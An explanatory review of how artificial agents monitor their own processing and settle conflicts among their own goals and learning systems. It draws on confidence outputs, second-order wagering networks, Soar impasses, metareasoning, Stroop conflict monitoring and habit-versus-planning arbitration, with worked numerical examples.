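# Self-monitoring and the resolution of internal conflict in artificial agents: what these functions do and how they are measured

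## What do monitoring and arbitration mean in an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. Some agents also have components that deal with the agent itself. These can perform self-monitoring, such as estimating how likely the agent's last decision is to be right, or arbitration, which means stepping in when two of the agent's goals favour incompatible actions. Psychologists study both as metacognition, or cognition about cognition, and AI researchers have recently adopted the term. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) surveys this line of AI research, which has had its own workshops since 2023.

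### A robot with two needs

A foraging robot is collecting objects in a field on a hot afternoon. Its battery is running down, its casing is warming up, and its camera detects a squat grey shape ahead that may be a charger or a crate. This example extends one from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which Vanderbilt University's *Intro to RL* (2019) relays. In the original, a robot decides whether to enter a new room in search of trash or start back towards its recharger, based on its charge level and how quickly and easily it has found the recharger before.

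Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the agent's policy so that it collects more reward over time. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's present state into a choice of action. For the foraging robot, the state would include the camera image, the charge level and the temperature. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a simple reward scheme for a robot of this kind, with 100 for any action that immediately connects it to the charger and 0 for every other action.

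The Auckland scheme does not reward the robot for keeping cool. A designer who cares about heat as well as charge has to give the robot two needs, meaning two internal variables it must hold near set values. The low battery is then a reason to drive to the shape at once, while the hot casing is a reason to stop the motors in the shade. This is internal conflict, a state in which two parts or needs of one agent favour incompatible actions. Arbitration is any process that settles the conflict so that one action goes ahead.

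Monitoring means producing a signal about the agent's own processing. Suppose the robot's vision network labels the shape "charger", and a second output gives a 0.6 chance that the label is right. The 0.6 is a monitoring signal because it concerns the robot's decision, not the shape. The battery gauge is a less clear case. It is inside the robot and its reading matters, but it measures stored energy, not how well the robot is processing the camera image. A policy can use the reading as another input alongside that image. Sutton and Barto's example doesn't require monitoring in this narrower sense either, because a policy can adapt to a history of easy and hard searches through ordinary learning.

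Control means using a monitoring signal to change processing or action. If the signal is only 0.6, the robot might roll two metres to the left and take a second picture before it commits its remaining charge.

### Two levels and two directions of flow

This pairing of monitoring with control comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object-level, which changes the state of that model. Control is the flow of information down, which can start, continue or end an activity at the object-level. The relation is asymmetric because the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Two department chairmen discussing their respective departments do not fit the scheme, because neither is above the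 other.

Nelson and Narens's main illustration is a student preparing for an examination. The student sets a target for how well to know each item, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and compares that judgement with the target. If the judgement falls short, the student studies longer or tries another strategy, then judges again. In a simple robot, the model at the meta-level may be just a single number, the confidence of 0.6, which is a looser use of "model" than Nelson and Narens had in mind. The robot's loop has the same form as the student's, in that it makes a judgement, compares it with a threshold, and then either looks again or drives on.

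Control, like speaking into a handset, brings back no information by itself, so Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. They described a spy-like mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that acts without feedback.

An engineer could build either monitoring or arbitration into the robot without the other. If the confidence output went only to a screen in the operator's office, the robot would monitor itself, perhaps very well, but drive exactly as it would without the screen. The engineer could instead leave out the confidence output and install a fixed rule: if the casing is above 60 degrees, stop; otherwise, if the battery is below a fifth, drive to the nearest grey shape. This robot would settle every conflict between heat and charge by reading its thermometer and battery gauge,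 but it would have no signal about whether its own decisions were any good. We therefore can't conclude that a robot monitors itself because it handles conflicts smoothly, or that its confidence affects its behaviour because it reports it.

Definitions of metacognition in the AI literature can include both monitoring and arbitration. Kralik, Lee and colleagues, in *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition*, count a process as metacognitive if it takes input from another process of the same type or sends output to one. They list arbitration under control and describe it as choosing among mutually exclusive systems. In their leading example, an account of human learning, a habit system and a planning system compete to direct behaviour, and an arbitrator gives more influence to whichever has recently made more reliable predictions. This arbitrator relies on monitoring, but arbitration can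 also follow a fixed rule, and an observer who sees only the chosen action may not be able to tell which is happening.

Researchers have since applied the scheme to language models, the programs that generate text. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) rewrote it as an algorithm in which a model would assess a problem's difficulty before starting to answer, but included no experiment to show that this works. Shakarian finds that the two halves of the scheme have developed unevenly, with the largest advances in detecting errors and very little work on systems that regulate their effort or decide whether a problem is worth continuing.

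### Being right and knowing when

When an agent produces a confidence signal, we can measure the accuracy of both its decisions and its confidence. First-order accuracy is how often its task decisions are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its correct decisions from its errors.

Suppose two robots each label 100 shapes and get 70 right. The first gives high confidence to 60 of its 70 correct labels and 6 of its 30 errors. The second gives high confidence to 35 of its correct labels and 15 of its errors, half of each. Their first-order accuracy is identical, but only the first robot's confidence helps an operator judge which labels are correct. A third robot might report high confidence every time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call an overall tendency toward high or low confidence metacognitive bias. They insist on separating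 it from sensitivity, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its errors, because agents with different biases may be equally sensitive. Several common scoring formulas mix bias with sensitivity.

The best-known human illustration is blindsight, which can follow damage to the primary visual cortex. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Christof Koch's *Betting on Consciousness*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment with one such patient, G.Y. On each trial he judged whether a faint grating was present, then bet a small or a large sum that he was right. He was right 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But he placed the large bet on only 48 percent of his correct choices, and so won less money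 than he could have, whereas he bet high when he was aware of the stimulus.

A shortage of large bets may mean that a person cannot tell good judgements from bad ones, or only that the person is cautious. Persaud, who devised the experiment with two colleagues, records two objections in *Post-decision wagering* (2009). Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a model which uses the same sensory evidence for the judgement and the bet can reproduce G.Y.'s pattern. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys winning it. Persaud replies to the first objection that, even if the evidence was the same, G.Y. used it profitably for the judgement but not for the bet. That may be so, but the 48 percent alone does not show that his sensitivity was low, because sensitivity also depends on how often large bets followed errors. Webb, Miyoshi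 and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, cite stronger evidence, which does make this comparison, that even when G.Y. expresses high confidence, his ratings barely predict whether he is right. *The nature of blindsight* reviews the separate dispute over whether blindsight is wholly unconscious vision.

Webb and colleagues also produced the same pattern in artificial neural networks. They trained the networks to classify images and, through a second output, to predict the probability that the classification was correct. They then imitated the brain damage by multiplying the activity of a network's first layer by 0.01. The damaged networks still classified well above chance, but their confidence ratings for correct and incorrect answers overlapped completely, so the ratings no longer helped to tell them apart. In undamaged networks, confidence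 was about as informative as the quality of the decisions allowed. The damaged layer feeds both outputs, and the researchers found that intact networks used one shared internal variable both to decide and to rate confidence. An agent without a separate monitor can therefore lose its metacognitive sensitivity while remaining competent at its task.

Conversely, *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) found metacognitive sensitivity in people whose judgments were no more accurate than chance. The 450 participants judged whether items obeyed a set of rules and rated their confidence each time. Scott and colleagues used part of each person's answers to identify those performing at chance, then tested those people's remaining answers. Accuracy was still no better than chance, but confidence was higher on the correct answers than on the wrong ones. Fleming and Lau reason that someone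 performing at pure chance should have no metacognitive sensitivity, because the correct answers are flukes and there is nothing to detect. The result is hard to reconcile with their argument unless confidence can draw on information that the decision did not use.

### The Stroop task

Laboratories also need a conflict that they can switch on and off, and they usually use a task from J. Ridley Stroop's *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). Stroop printed colour words in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. People name the ink colour more slowly, and make more mistakes, than when they name a neutral patch of colour. According to MacLeod's *The Stroop Effect*, the central finding is that people cannot ignore the word even when told to. Stroop found little interference in the other direction, when people read the words aloud and ignored the ink.

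The task suits research on agents because it isolates the elements of a conflict. One stimulus sets off two responses, "red" and "green", and the speaker can give only one. The experimenter can remove the conflict by printing "green" in green, and the difference in speed or errors between the two conditions measures the effect of the conflict. Researchers can give the same test to a neural network with separate inputs for the word, the ink color and the instruction.

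The Stroop task is easier to score than the robot's dilemma because the instruction to name the ink makes one response correct on each trial. The robot has no instruction for weighing heat against battery charge. A Stroop effect alone is evidence of conflict, but not of monitoring. A network in which the instruction only strengthens the ink pathway by a fixed amount could respond more slowly and less accurately to mismatched words without any component that registers the mismatch.

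### Three questions for an experiment

An experimenter therefore needs to find out whether a self-monitoring agent's signal is accurate, whether the agent's behaviour depends on that signal, and whether that dependence helps.

A log of the robot's decisions and confidence ratings is enough to check whether labels rated 0.9 turn out right more often than labels rated 0.6. This check works equally well for the robot whose ratings go only to the office screen.

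Dependence is harder to establish. If the robot slows down before blurred shapes, its low confidence may be the cause, or the robot may be responding to the blur because it has learned that blurred shapes seldom lead to reward. The second explanation is reward following, a learned link between outside cues, actions and reward that involves no signal about the robot's own processing. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the confidence signal while keeping the scene the same, and see whether the driving changes. Dependence can also be partial. Nelson and Narens report that people spent longer on the items they judged harder, but that the correlation was far from perfect, so something besides the judgement also affected how long people studied.

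An agent may also rely on a misleading signal. Nelson and Narens describe a 1988 experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure of getting it right on the coming test. The students stopped when they felt ready, then recalled 49 percent of the items. They may have been judging what was still fresh in short-term memory, since early results suggested that judgements made after a short delay predicted later recall better.

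An agent may use an accurate monitoring signal and still not benefit from it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 shapes the robot labels as chargers are crates, that each wasted trip uses 10 units of charge, and that the robot's confidence signal identifies all 20 crates with no false alarms. If the robot takes a second look whenever its confidence is low, and each look uses 12 units, it uses 240 units to save 200. If each look used 2 units, the same signal would leave the robot 160 units better off. The loss in the first case comes from the control rule, and improving the monitor would not prevent it.

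Shakarian's survey gives examples of this mismatch in both directions. It cites a theorem about systems that assign several labels at once: a detector may spot errors very accurately and still not raise overall accuracy, because knowing that a label is wrong does not mean knowing the right one. The theorem covers only simple relabelling. In the other direction, a system that turns word problems into equations calls on a more powerful language model when it suspects an error. Fewer than half of its alarms were justified (a precision of 0.488), yet its overall accuracy reached 0.877. Poor precision matters less when a false alarm only triggers an extra call to the stronger model. But Shakarian gives no figure for the same system with the alarms switched off, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.877 came from the monitoring.

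## How can an agent be built to monitor its own processing?

An engineer who wants the foraging robot to produce its figure of 0.6 has to decide what information to base it on and what will raise or lower it during training. The most direct method is to give the network a second output and train that output on the robot's record of right and wrong labels.

### A confidence output

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built an agent of this kind for a small grid world. One of two cues appears briefly, degraded by noise, and the agent moves to one of two zones to report which cue appeared. On half of the trials, it must then output a confidence between 0 and 1.

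The confidence comes from a self-model, a component that takes the agent's internal states as input and summarises them. Phua's self-model receives 89 numbers: 64 from the agent's recurrent memory (activity that the network carries over from one step to the next), 16 from a shared store that holds the cue, 7 scores for the available actions, and 2 measures of uncertainty. It does not receive the grid directly. It condenses the 89 numbers into 64, which are the only input to the confidence output.

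Phua trained the agent to imitate a solver program that always gives the right answer. At each report, the target for the confidence output is 1 if the agent's own top-scoring response is correct and 0 if it is not. The solver's answers determine which responses count as correct, so the confidence output learns to predict when the agent is wrong.

The training loss, meaning the number that training reduces, is the binary cross-entropy:

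L = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Here c is the confidence and y is the target. Suppose the foraging robot labels a crate "charger", so that y = 0 and only the second term counts. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, at a confidence of 0.95, which is more than three times the loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, at a confidence of 0.6. Always reporting low confidence doesn't minimize the loss either, because when the label is correct, the loss is 0.51 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.05 at 0.95. For a type of shape that the robot labels correctly 80 percent of the time, the average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8. An operator can therefore read the output as a probability, as long as the shapes in the field resemble those in training.

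In Phua's task, the agent bets if its confidence is above 0.5, and wins or loses 1. Otherwise it opts out and receives 0. A bet with probability p of winning is worth 2p − 1 on average, so 0.5 is the right threshold if the confidence is accurate. The choice of zone does not depend on the self-model in this experiment, because the policy reads the shared store directly. For a later experiment, Phua routed the standard agent's policy through the self-model as well.

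An output can be called "confidence" without being trained on whether the agent's decisions are correct. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave a small reinforcement-learning agent an output of this kind, which could take values between 0 and 1. In the run that Xie examined most closely, it stayed near 0.47 throughout.

Answer keys are often expensive to produce, so engineers have found several ways to get more use out of one. In one system that Shakarian describes, a network fills in a Sudoku grid, a second network trained on artificially generated errors marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver redoes them. Another approach is to train several extra networks on the same task and learn which of their disagreements with the main network indicate an error. A third is to check the output against rules that people write or a program extracts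 from training data. For language models, developers train critique models, which flag possible errors and comment on them in words.

### Prediction of the agent's own next state

Xie's agent also has a monitor that doesn't need to be given correct answers. The agent moves around a ring, looking for food and avoiding predators. Its network has three layers that change at different speeds, and the activity of each layer is a list of 32 numbers. At every step, a small predictor compresses each list to 8 numbers, then expands it into a prediction of the layer's activity one step later. At the next step, the agent computes its surprise signal by averaging the squared differences between the predicted and actual activity.

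If the predictor expected two units to be at 0.2 and 0.5, and they are actually at 0.2 and −0.1, the squared differences are 0 and 0.36, and the surprise is their mean, 0.18. Training reduces this same number, using the agent's own later internal activity as the target. The agent separately predicts its next observation of the world, but the surprise signal measures only errors in predicting its internal activity.

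A second module forecasts five steps ahead. It compresses all 96 numbers to 16, expands them into a forecast, and scores that forecast against a stored record five steps later. It also learns a score for how predictable each layer is. The slowest layer is the most predictable because it changes least from one step to the next.

Xie connected these signals to behaviour in two ways. In the add-on version, the policy receives them as extra inputs, which it can learn to use or ignore. In the integrated version, the three layers exchange information when surprise exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise every ten steps. The five-step forecast goes directly into the policy. Training scales the agent's incentive to explore by 1.5 − c, where c is the confidence output, so lower confidence encourages more exploration. Neither version did significantly better than an agent without the modules.

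The surprise signal needs careful interpretation. In the add-on run that Xie plotted, it rose to a plateau within about 200 steps and stayed there, even when a predator caught the agent. Training can also lower surprise without improving the predictor, by making the layers' activity easier to predict. Xie suspects that this pressure toward predictability may make the layers less useful for choosing actions.

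Signals of this sort could also control how an agent learns. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a controller, System M, that would use internally generated signals to switch an agent between learning by watching and learning by acting. The paper is a roadmap for research, and they point out that human engineers now make those switches by hand.

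### Second-order networks

The idea of training one network to represent the activity of another predates both of these agents and comes largely from work by the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and colleagues in Brussels. A network that learns to predict the next letter in a sequence develops a structured internal representation of the rules behind the sequence, but it can use that representation only to predict letters, and nothing else in the system can use it. To address this, the group added a second network that takes the first network's activity as input and forms a new representation of it.

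Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (*Know thyself*, 2010) built three such pairs of networks to imitate human wagering experiments, including the one with the blindsight patient G.Y. In two of the pairs, the first network learns to reproduce its input at its output. Fixed connections subtract each output from the matching input, which gives a pattern of errors across the whole stimulus. The second network takes this pattern as input and activates one of two units, for a high or a low wager. It is trained to wager high when the first network's response is correct and low when it is wrong.

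A second network trained in this way might just memorise which stimuli call for a high wager. To prevent that in the second simulation, Pasquali and colleagues first trained the pair on random patterns, letting the first network learn only half of them. They then reset the first network and froze the second. When the first network then learned strings of letters from an artificial grammar, the second had to judge its performance on material new to both. After brief training, the first network classified 71.8 percent of strings correctly, but only 56 percent of the wagers were advantageous, meaning high after a correct answer or low after an error. People who have learned a grammar without being told its rules show a similar pattern.

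To model blindsight, Pasquali and colleagues added noise to the stimuli. Accuracy fell only from 80.0 to 78.5 percent, while advantageous wagers fell from 66 to 48.5 percent of trials. The wagers still separated correct answers from errors, although Pasquali and colleagues describe the wagering as at chance. With noise, the networks bet high after 37 percent of correct answers and 9 percent of errors, compared with 63 and 22.5 percent without noise. The main change was that the networks bet low more often, which in Fleming and Lau's terms is largely a shift in bias.

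The third simulation imitated a card game in which some decks pay better than others. The second network took input from the first network's hidden units, the ones between input and output, and was trained to wager high if the chosen card brought a reward. A sensible choice of deck can still turn up a losing card, so the training target reflected the outcome of the decision rather than its quality.

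Later work in reinforcement learning adopted the outcome target. Juan David Vargas and colleagues' MAPS (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025) adds a second network to agents that play simple video games. At each step, this network is trained to wager high if the last reward was above a running average of recent rewards. A good move made when rewards are scarce therefore gets a low target. An agent could learn to meet this target by recognising situations in which rewards are plentiful, which is knowledge about the game rather than about its own processing. On its own, the second network brought no significant gain in either of the two single-player games reported.

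The thesis *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025) applies the idea of self-monitoring more loosely. Its agents learn one game after another. A "teacher" network, with weights frozen after the previous game, limits changes to a "student" network that is learning the current one. This protects old skills, but the teacher does not estimate whether the student's current decision is right.

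*Meta-representations as representations of processes* argues for another variant, in which the second level describes the computation itself, for instance through a network's weights or the joint pattern of its inputs and outputs. Each network would then be a point in a space where similar networks are close together, much as words of similar meaning are in language software. A system could use this space to compare its own component networks.

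The Brussels group ties its design to a theory of consciousness. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues hold that the brain continually and unconsciously learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, and that experience depends on this. Pasquali and colleagues more cautiously offered the mechanism in their networks as a basic principle of metacognition, without claiming that it is necessary or sufficient for awareness.

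### Impasses and the Common Model of Cognition

Another approach uses symbolic cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose programs meant to resemble the human mind. They store knowledge as explicit facts and rules. A working memory holds the current situation and goals, and on each cycle the program checks its rules against this memory to select one action.

In Soar, one of the best-known cognitive architectures, the rules sometimes fail to select anything, which is called an impasse. Soar responds by adding a structure called a substate to working memory, which records why the choice failed and gives the agent a place to work on the problem. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has run out of memorised chess openings. No rule picks a move, so Soar creates a substate, where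 the agent tries out the available moves on internal copies of the board and compares the resulting positions. Once it chooses a move, the impasse ends and ordinary processing resumes.

This signal needs no training because the architecture records the failure when it occurs. The agent's rules can then use the record like any other item in working memory.

Laird and colleagues want to extend this to every part of an agent. Their starting point is the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus description of what Soar and similar architectures, such as ACT-R and Sigma, have in common. They propose three additions:

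- Each module, such as memory retrieval or vision, would have a process-state buffer, a slot in working memory that reports how the module is doing. It could hold the success or failure of a request, a degree of certainty, a partial result, or a sign that an answer exists but has not come to mind.
- An episodic memory would record the contents of working memory over time, so that the agent could go back over its earlier reasoning.
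- Working memory would be able to hold hypothetical situations, similar enough to real ones for the agent's usual rules to apply, but marked so that the agent does not confuse them with reality.

Existing architectures have some of the parts an agent needs to monitor its own processing. Soar has a separate episodic memory, which ACT-R and Sigma lack. Soar and Sigma can hold hypothetical situations in substates, while ACT-R programmers have to use their own conventions for this.

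Two of the worked examples show how the additions would function. In the first, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe", which the buffer marks as uncommon. The agent searches its episodic memory for an occasion when "tripe" was the answer and finds none, but the buffer also marks the word as very familiar. A rare word that feels familiar has probably come up in an earlier game, so the agent discards it. In the second, an instructor tells a one-armed robot to get faster at putting leftovers in the refrigerator. The robot replays its behaviour and finds that it keeps closing the door and immediately reopening it. It then imagines the end of one trip with food still on the counter, and learns not to close the door in that situation.

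The agent uses the same rules and the same cycle to deal with the chessboard and with its own failure to choose a move, so it has no separate meta-level of the kind that Nelson and Narens described. The drawback is that the agent can reason only about what appears in working memory, because it cannot inspect its long-term memories.

Laird and colleagues illustrate the proposal but do not test it. There is also little earlier evidence from symbolic systems. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), about a third of the architectures it surveyed supported metacognition, but developers had shown it to be useful only in limited domains, such as solving analogies in a miniature world.

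### Thinking as an action with a price

An impasse triggers further thinking without an estimate of its value. Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, provides that estimate by treating each computation as an action that the agent can choose whether to take. Oh and Gobet summarise the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. The agent should think further only if this value is positive.

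For example, if the foraging robot drives to the grey shape and finds a charger, it gains a net 50 units of charge. If the shape is a crate, it loses 30. Going to a distant charger it already knows would give it a net gain of 20. If its confidence that the shape is a charger is 0.6, driving to the shape gains 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18 units on average, so the known charger is the better choice.

The robot could also run the picture through a larger vision network, which takes 4 units. Suppose for simplicity that this network is never wrong. It has a 0.6 chance of confirming a charger, worth 50, and a 0.4 chance of revealing a crate and sending the robot to the known charger, worth 20. The average is 38, which is 18 more than the robot can get by deciding now. The computation takes only 4, so the robot should run the network.

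At a confidence of 0.95, the robot should instead drive straight to the shape, which is now worth 46. Running the larger network first would raise this to 48.5, but the gain of 2.5 is less than the 4 deducted for running it. The same computation is worthwhile in the first case because there is a real chance that it will change what the robot does.

The rule is harder to apply when computations build on one another. Examining one branch of a plan may change nothing until the agent has examined a second branch too, so an agent that estimates the value of each computation separately could stop too early. Oh and Gobet describe a model of human planning by Callaway and colleagues that deals with this by treating deliberation as a sequence of decisions, in which the value of a computation includes the value of the later computations it makes possible.

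The agent also needs to estimate the gain from thinking before it does the thinking, and it can learn to do this from experience. Another model that Oh and Gobet review learns which way of reasoning tends to suit each type of problem. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) proposes a module that records the system's past decisions, the time and memory they used, and the rewards they brought. When a fast solver suggests an answer, the module either accepts it or goes on to assess whether to call a slower solver.

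Researchers have also built the trade-off into the training of language models. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for each passage of reasoning it writes before answering. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (a word or word fragment) in the passage. Suppose a 500-token passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. The reward is ln 4 − 0.5, or about 0.89. If a passage of the same length on an easier question raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.95, the reward is about −0.45. Models trained this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The reward can be calculated only during training, because it requires the correct answer. After training, the model has learned to write more or less depending on the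 problem, but it has no component that calculates the value of each computation.

### Where the signal comes from

All of these designs send a signal about some feature of the agent's processing to another part of the agent. They differ mainly in what makes the signal accurate. Phua's confidence output and the wagering networks depend on supervision, so training requires known answers, or at least known outcomes. Xie's surprise signal depends on prediction, and the target is what happens next. A Soar impasse is part of the architecture's own operation and needs no training. The value of computation is a rule for using signals like these, and it needs a probability as input.

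Each of these methods can miss an ordinary mistake, for a different reason. Suppose the robot labels a new model of crate "charger" because the crate looks almost exactly like a charger. A supervised confidence output will be low only if training included similar mistakes. The surprise signal may stay flat, because the robot's internal activity follows the same course as it does in front of a real charger. A Soar-like controller with a rule for approaching chargers will reach no impasse, since the rule selects an action. And if the confidence output is 0.95, the metareasoning rule will not use 4 units to run the larger network, the only component that could have caught the error.

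## How can an agent settle conflicts among its own signals?

Even when a signal is accurate, an agent must choose what to do if another signal favours a different action. The foraging robot's vision network may have evidence for both "charger" and "crate". Its usual route home may differ from the one it would plan from its map. It may need charge and cooling at the same time. Researchers have developed different rules for resolving these conflicts between responses, between learning systems and between needs, and only some of the rules depend on monitoring.

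### Competing responses

In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, such as "red" printed in green. Psychologists attribute their success to cognitive control, which strengthens the processing of the ink relative to the word. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) pointed out that most theories of control did not explain what activates it, which left control resembling a separate agent inside the head that somehow knows when to step in.

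In one proposal, conflict itself triggers changes in control. A monitor measures the extent to which incompatible responses are active at the same time. The control component receives this measurement and adjusts how strongly it influences processing.

A simple measure of conflict multiplies the activations of two competing responses. If the unit for "green" is at 0.9 and the unit for "red" is at 0.1, the conflict is 0.09. If both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. The product depends on the strength of the responses as well as their balance. Two units at 0.1 are evenly matched, but their conflict is only 0.01 because neither response is close to happening.

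The conflict on one trial can then set the level of control on the next. Suppose control runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much the network amplifies the ink pathway. As an illustrative rule, let the new level be 0.8 times the old level plus 0.2 times a conflict score. The score is 4 times the product of the two activations, so an even split scores 1. Starting from 0.5, control rises to 0.6 after a trial with activations of 0.5 and 0.5, and falls to about 0.47 after one with 0.9 and 0.1. A stronger ink pathway gives "green" a bigger lead on the next mismatched word, so conflict drops and control gradually falls.

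A loop like this explains changes in performance that a fixed instruction to attend to the ink would not. Botvinick and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed more Stroop interference on the first one or two trials of a block than later, and less interference when mismatched words were common than when they were rare. In both cases, control would have built up in response to earlier conflict. People also tend to respond more slowly and more accurately just after making an error.

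Brain scans gave the theory its other main support. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is more active when the word and the ink disagree than when they match. It is also more active when people have to replace a well-practised response with a new one, whether they respond by moving their eyes, pressing a button or speaking. Botvinick and colleagues added a conflict measure to existing models of such tasks to see whether it could reproduce this pattern of activity. Such simulations can show that conflict is enough to explain the data, but not that the region computes it. Botvinick and colleagues regard conflict as only one of several events the region responds to.

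The conflict signal is a form of monitoring because it measures the activity of the agent's own response units. Unlike Phua's confidence output, it doesn't require training on known answers. It is closer to an impasse in Soar, a comparison Botvinick and colleagues also make. Unlike an impasse, though, conflict comes in degrees.

The signal does not select "red" or "green", so the network still needs a way to settle the current trial, such as letting the response units suppress each other until one wins. The signal can also miss confident mistakes, as a trained confidence output can, because activations of 0.95 and 0.05 give a conflict below 0.05 whether or not the stronger response is right.

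### Habit against planning

A conflict can also arise between two systems that learn about the same actions in different ways. Suppose the robot has turned left at a shed for weeks and found a charger each time. A model-free system stores a value for turning left, meaning an estimate of the future reward that the turn will bring, and adjusts it by trial and error. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* gives the update in a standard form:

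error = r + Q(next) − Q(current)

change in Q(current) = α × error

Here r is the reward just received, Q(current) is the stored value of the action just taken, Q(next) is the value of the action that follows, and α is the learning rate. Suppose turning left has a stored value of 5, but this time the turn brings no reward and leads to a spot where the next action is worth 3. The error is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value drops only to 4.8, so the robot may make many wasted trips before its habit changes.

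A model-based system learns which situation follows each action, then works out the value of an action by looking ahead. Its error signal, the state prediction error, measures the gap between the situation it predicted and the one it reached. If the robot finds a locked gate beyond the shed, the system can correct that one entry in its map and immediately plan a different route. Planning this way takes more computation, and errors in the map can lead to poor plans.

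When the planning and habit systems disagree, the agent needs a way to decide how much weight to give each. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes an early account, proposed by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in 2005, in which the system with the least uncertain value predictions takes control. This rule is appealing because it explains why control might shift from planning to habit. Planning is useful early on because a few observations can improve the whole map, whereas habits become dependable only after long experience.

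Kralik and colleagues use Lee and colleagues' 2014 version of the arbitrator as their leading example of metacognition. It evaluates the planning system by its state prediction errors and the habit system by its reward prediction errors. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies a model of this type to obsessive-compulsive disorder, estimates the habit system's uncertainty from the size of its reward prediction errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. Frequent large errors therefore reduce the habit system's influence, even when rewards are better than predicted.

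The arbitrator can hand over control completely or mix the two sets of values. Suppose the planning system values turning left at 2 and turning right at 4, while the habit system values them at 5 and 3. If w is the weight on the planning system, the mixed values are:

left = 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w

right = 4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w

The two turns have equal value at w = 0.5. At w = 0.4, turning left is worth 3.8 and turning right 3.4, so the robot follows its habit and turns left. At w = 0.6, the values are 3.2 and 3.6, so it turns right. The choice changes because the arbitrator has revised its estimate of how reliable each system is, while the values each system assigns to the turns are unchanged.

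The tipping point is 0.5 here only because each system values its best action 2 points above the other action. If the habit system valued turning left at 9 instead of 5, the choice would flip at a weight of 0.75. A rule that gave full control to the more reliable system would still switch at 0.5. A mixture takes account of the size of each system's margin, which helps if the two sets of values are on the same scale and introduces error if they are not.

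Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a multi-step decision task in which habit and planning led to different patterns of choice, and found signs of both in people's behaviour. They also found both kinds of prediction in the ventral striatum, a brain area that researchers had associated with model-free learning. The proportions matched those that best explained people's choices. This challenges the idea that the brain has two separate systems with an arbitrator between them, though an engineer can still build an agent that way.

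### Reactions to cues

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food, although salivating didn't bring the food. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning and contrast it with instrumental learning, in which an animal learns what its actions achieve. The two can conflict when a cue associated with harm lies on the best route to a reward.

Two papers from one group add Pavlovian reactions to agents that also have habits and plans. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the design, and *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) developed it. In both, four simulated agents search a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells for a hidden radio beacon. Some cells are gates, which lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon. Others have no GPS, so an agent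 there loses track of its own position and cannot locate the beacon accurately.

In Shan and colleagues' version, each move's score is its instrumental value plus a Pavlovian bias. The bias is positive for moves through a gate into the clear and negative for moves into an area without GPS. Its size is the agent's learned value for its present position. For example, suppose moving left has an instrumental value of 6 and moving right a value of 4, but the cell on the left has no GPS. If the present position has a value of 3, the scores are 3 for left and 4 for right, and the agent becomes more likely to go right.

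The bias has an effect only if it differs between moves. The agents choose moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 3 from scores of 6 and 4 would leave 3 and 1, which are still 2 apart, so the probabilities would stay the same.

The agent arbitrates between habit and planning by counting. It classifies each prediction error as close to zero, clearly negative or clearly positive. If z of a system's n predictions had errors close to zero, its reliability is:

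R = z(n + 1)/(n − z)

The weight on planning is the planning system's reliability divided by the sum of both reliabilities. Suppose 80 of the planning system's 100 predictions were accurate, and 50 of the habit system's 100. Their reliabilities are 404 and 101, so planning gets a weight of 404/505, or 0.8. In the shed example, turning left would then be worth 2.6 and turning right 3.8.

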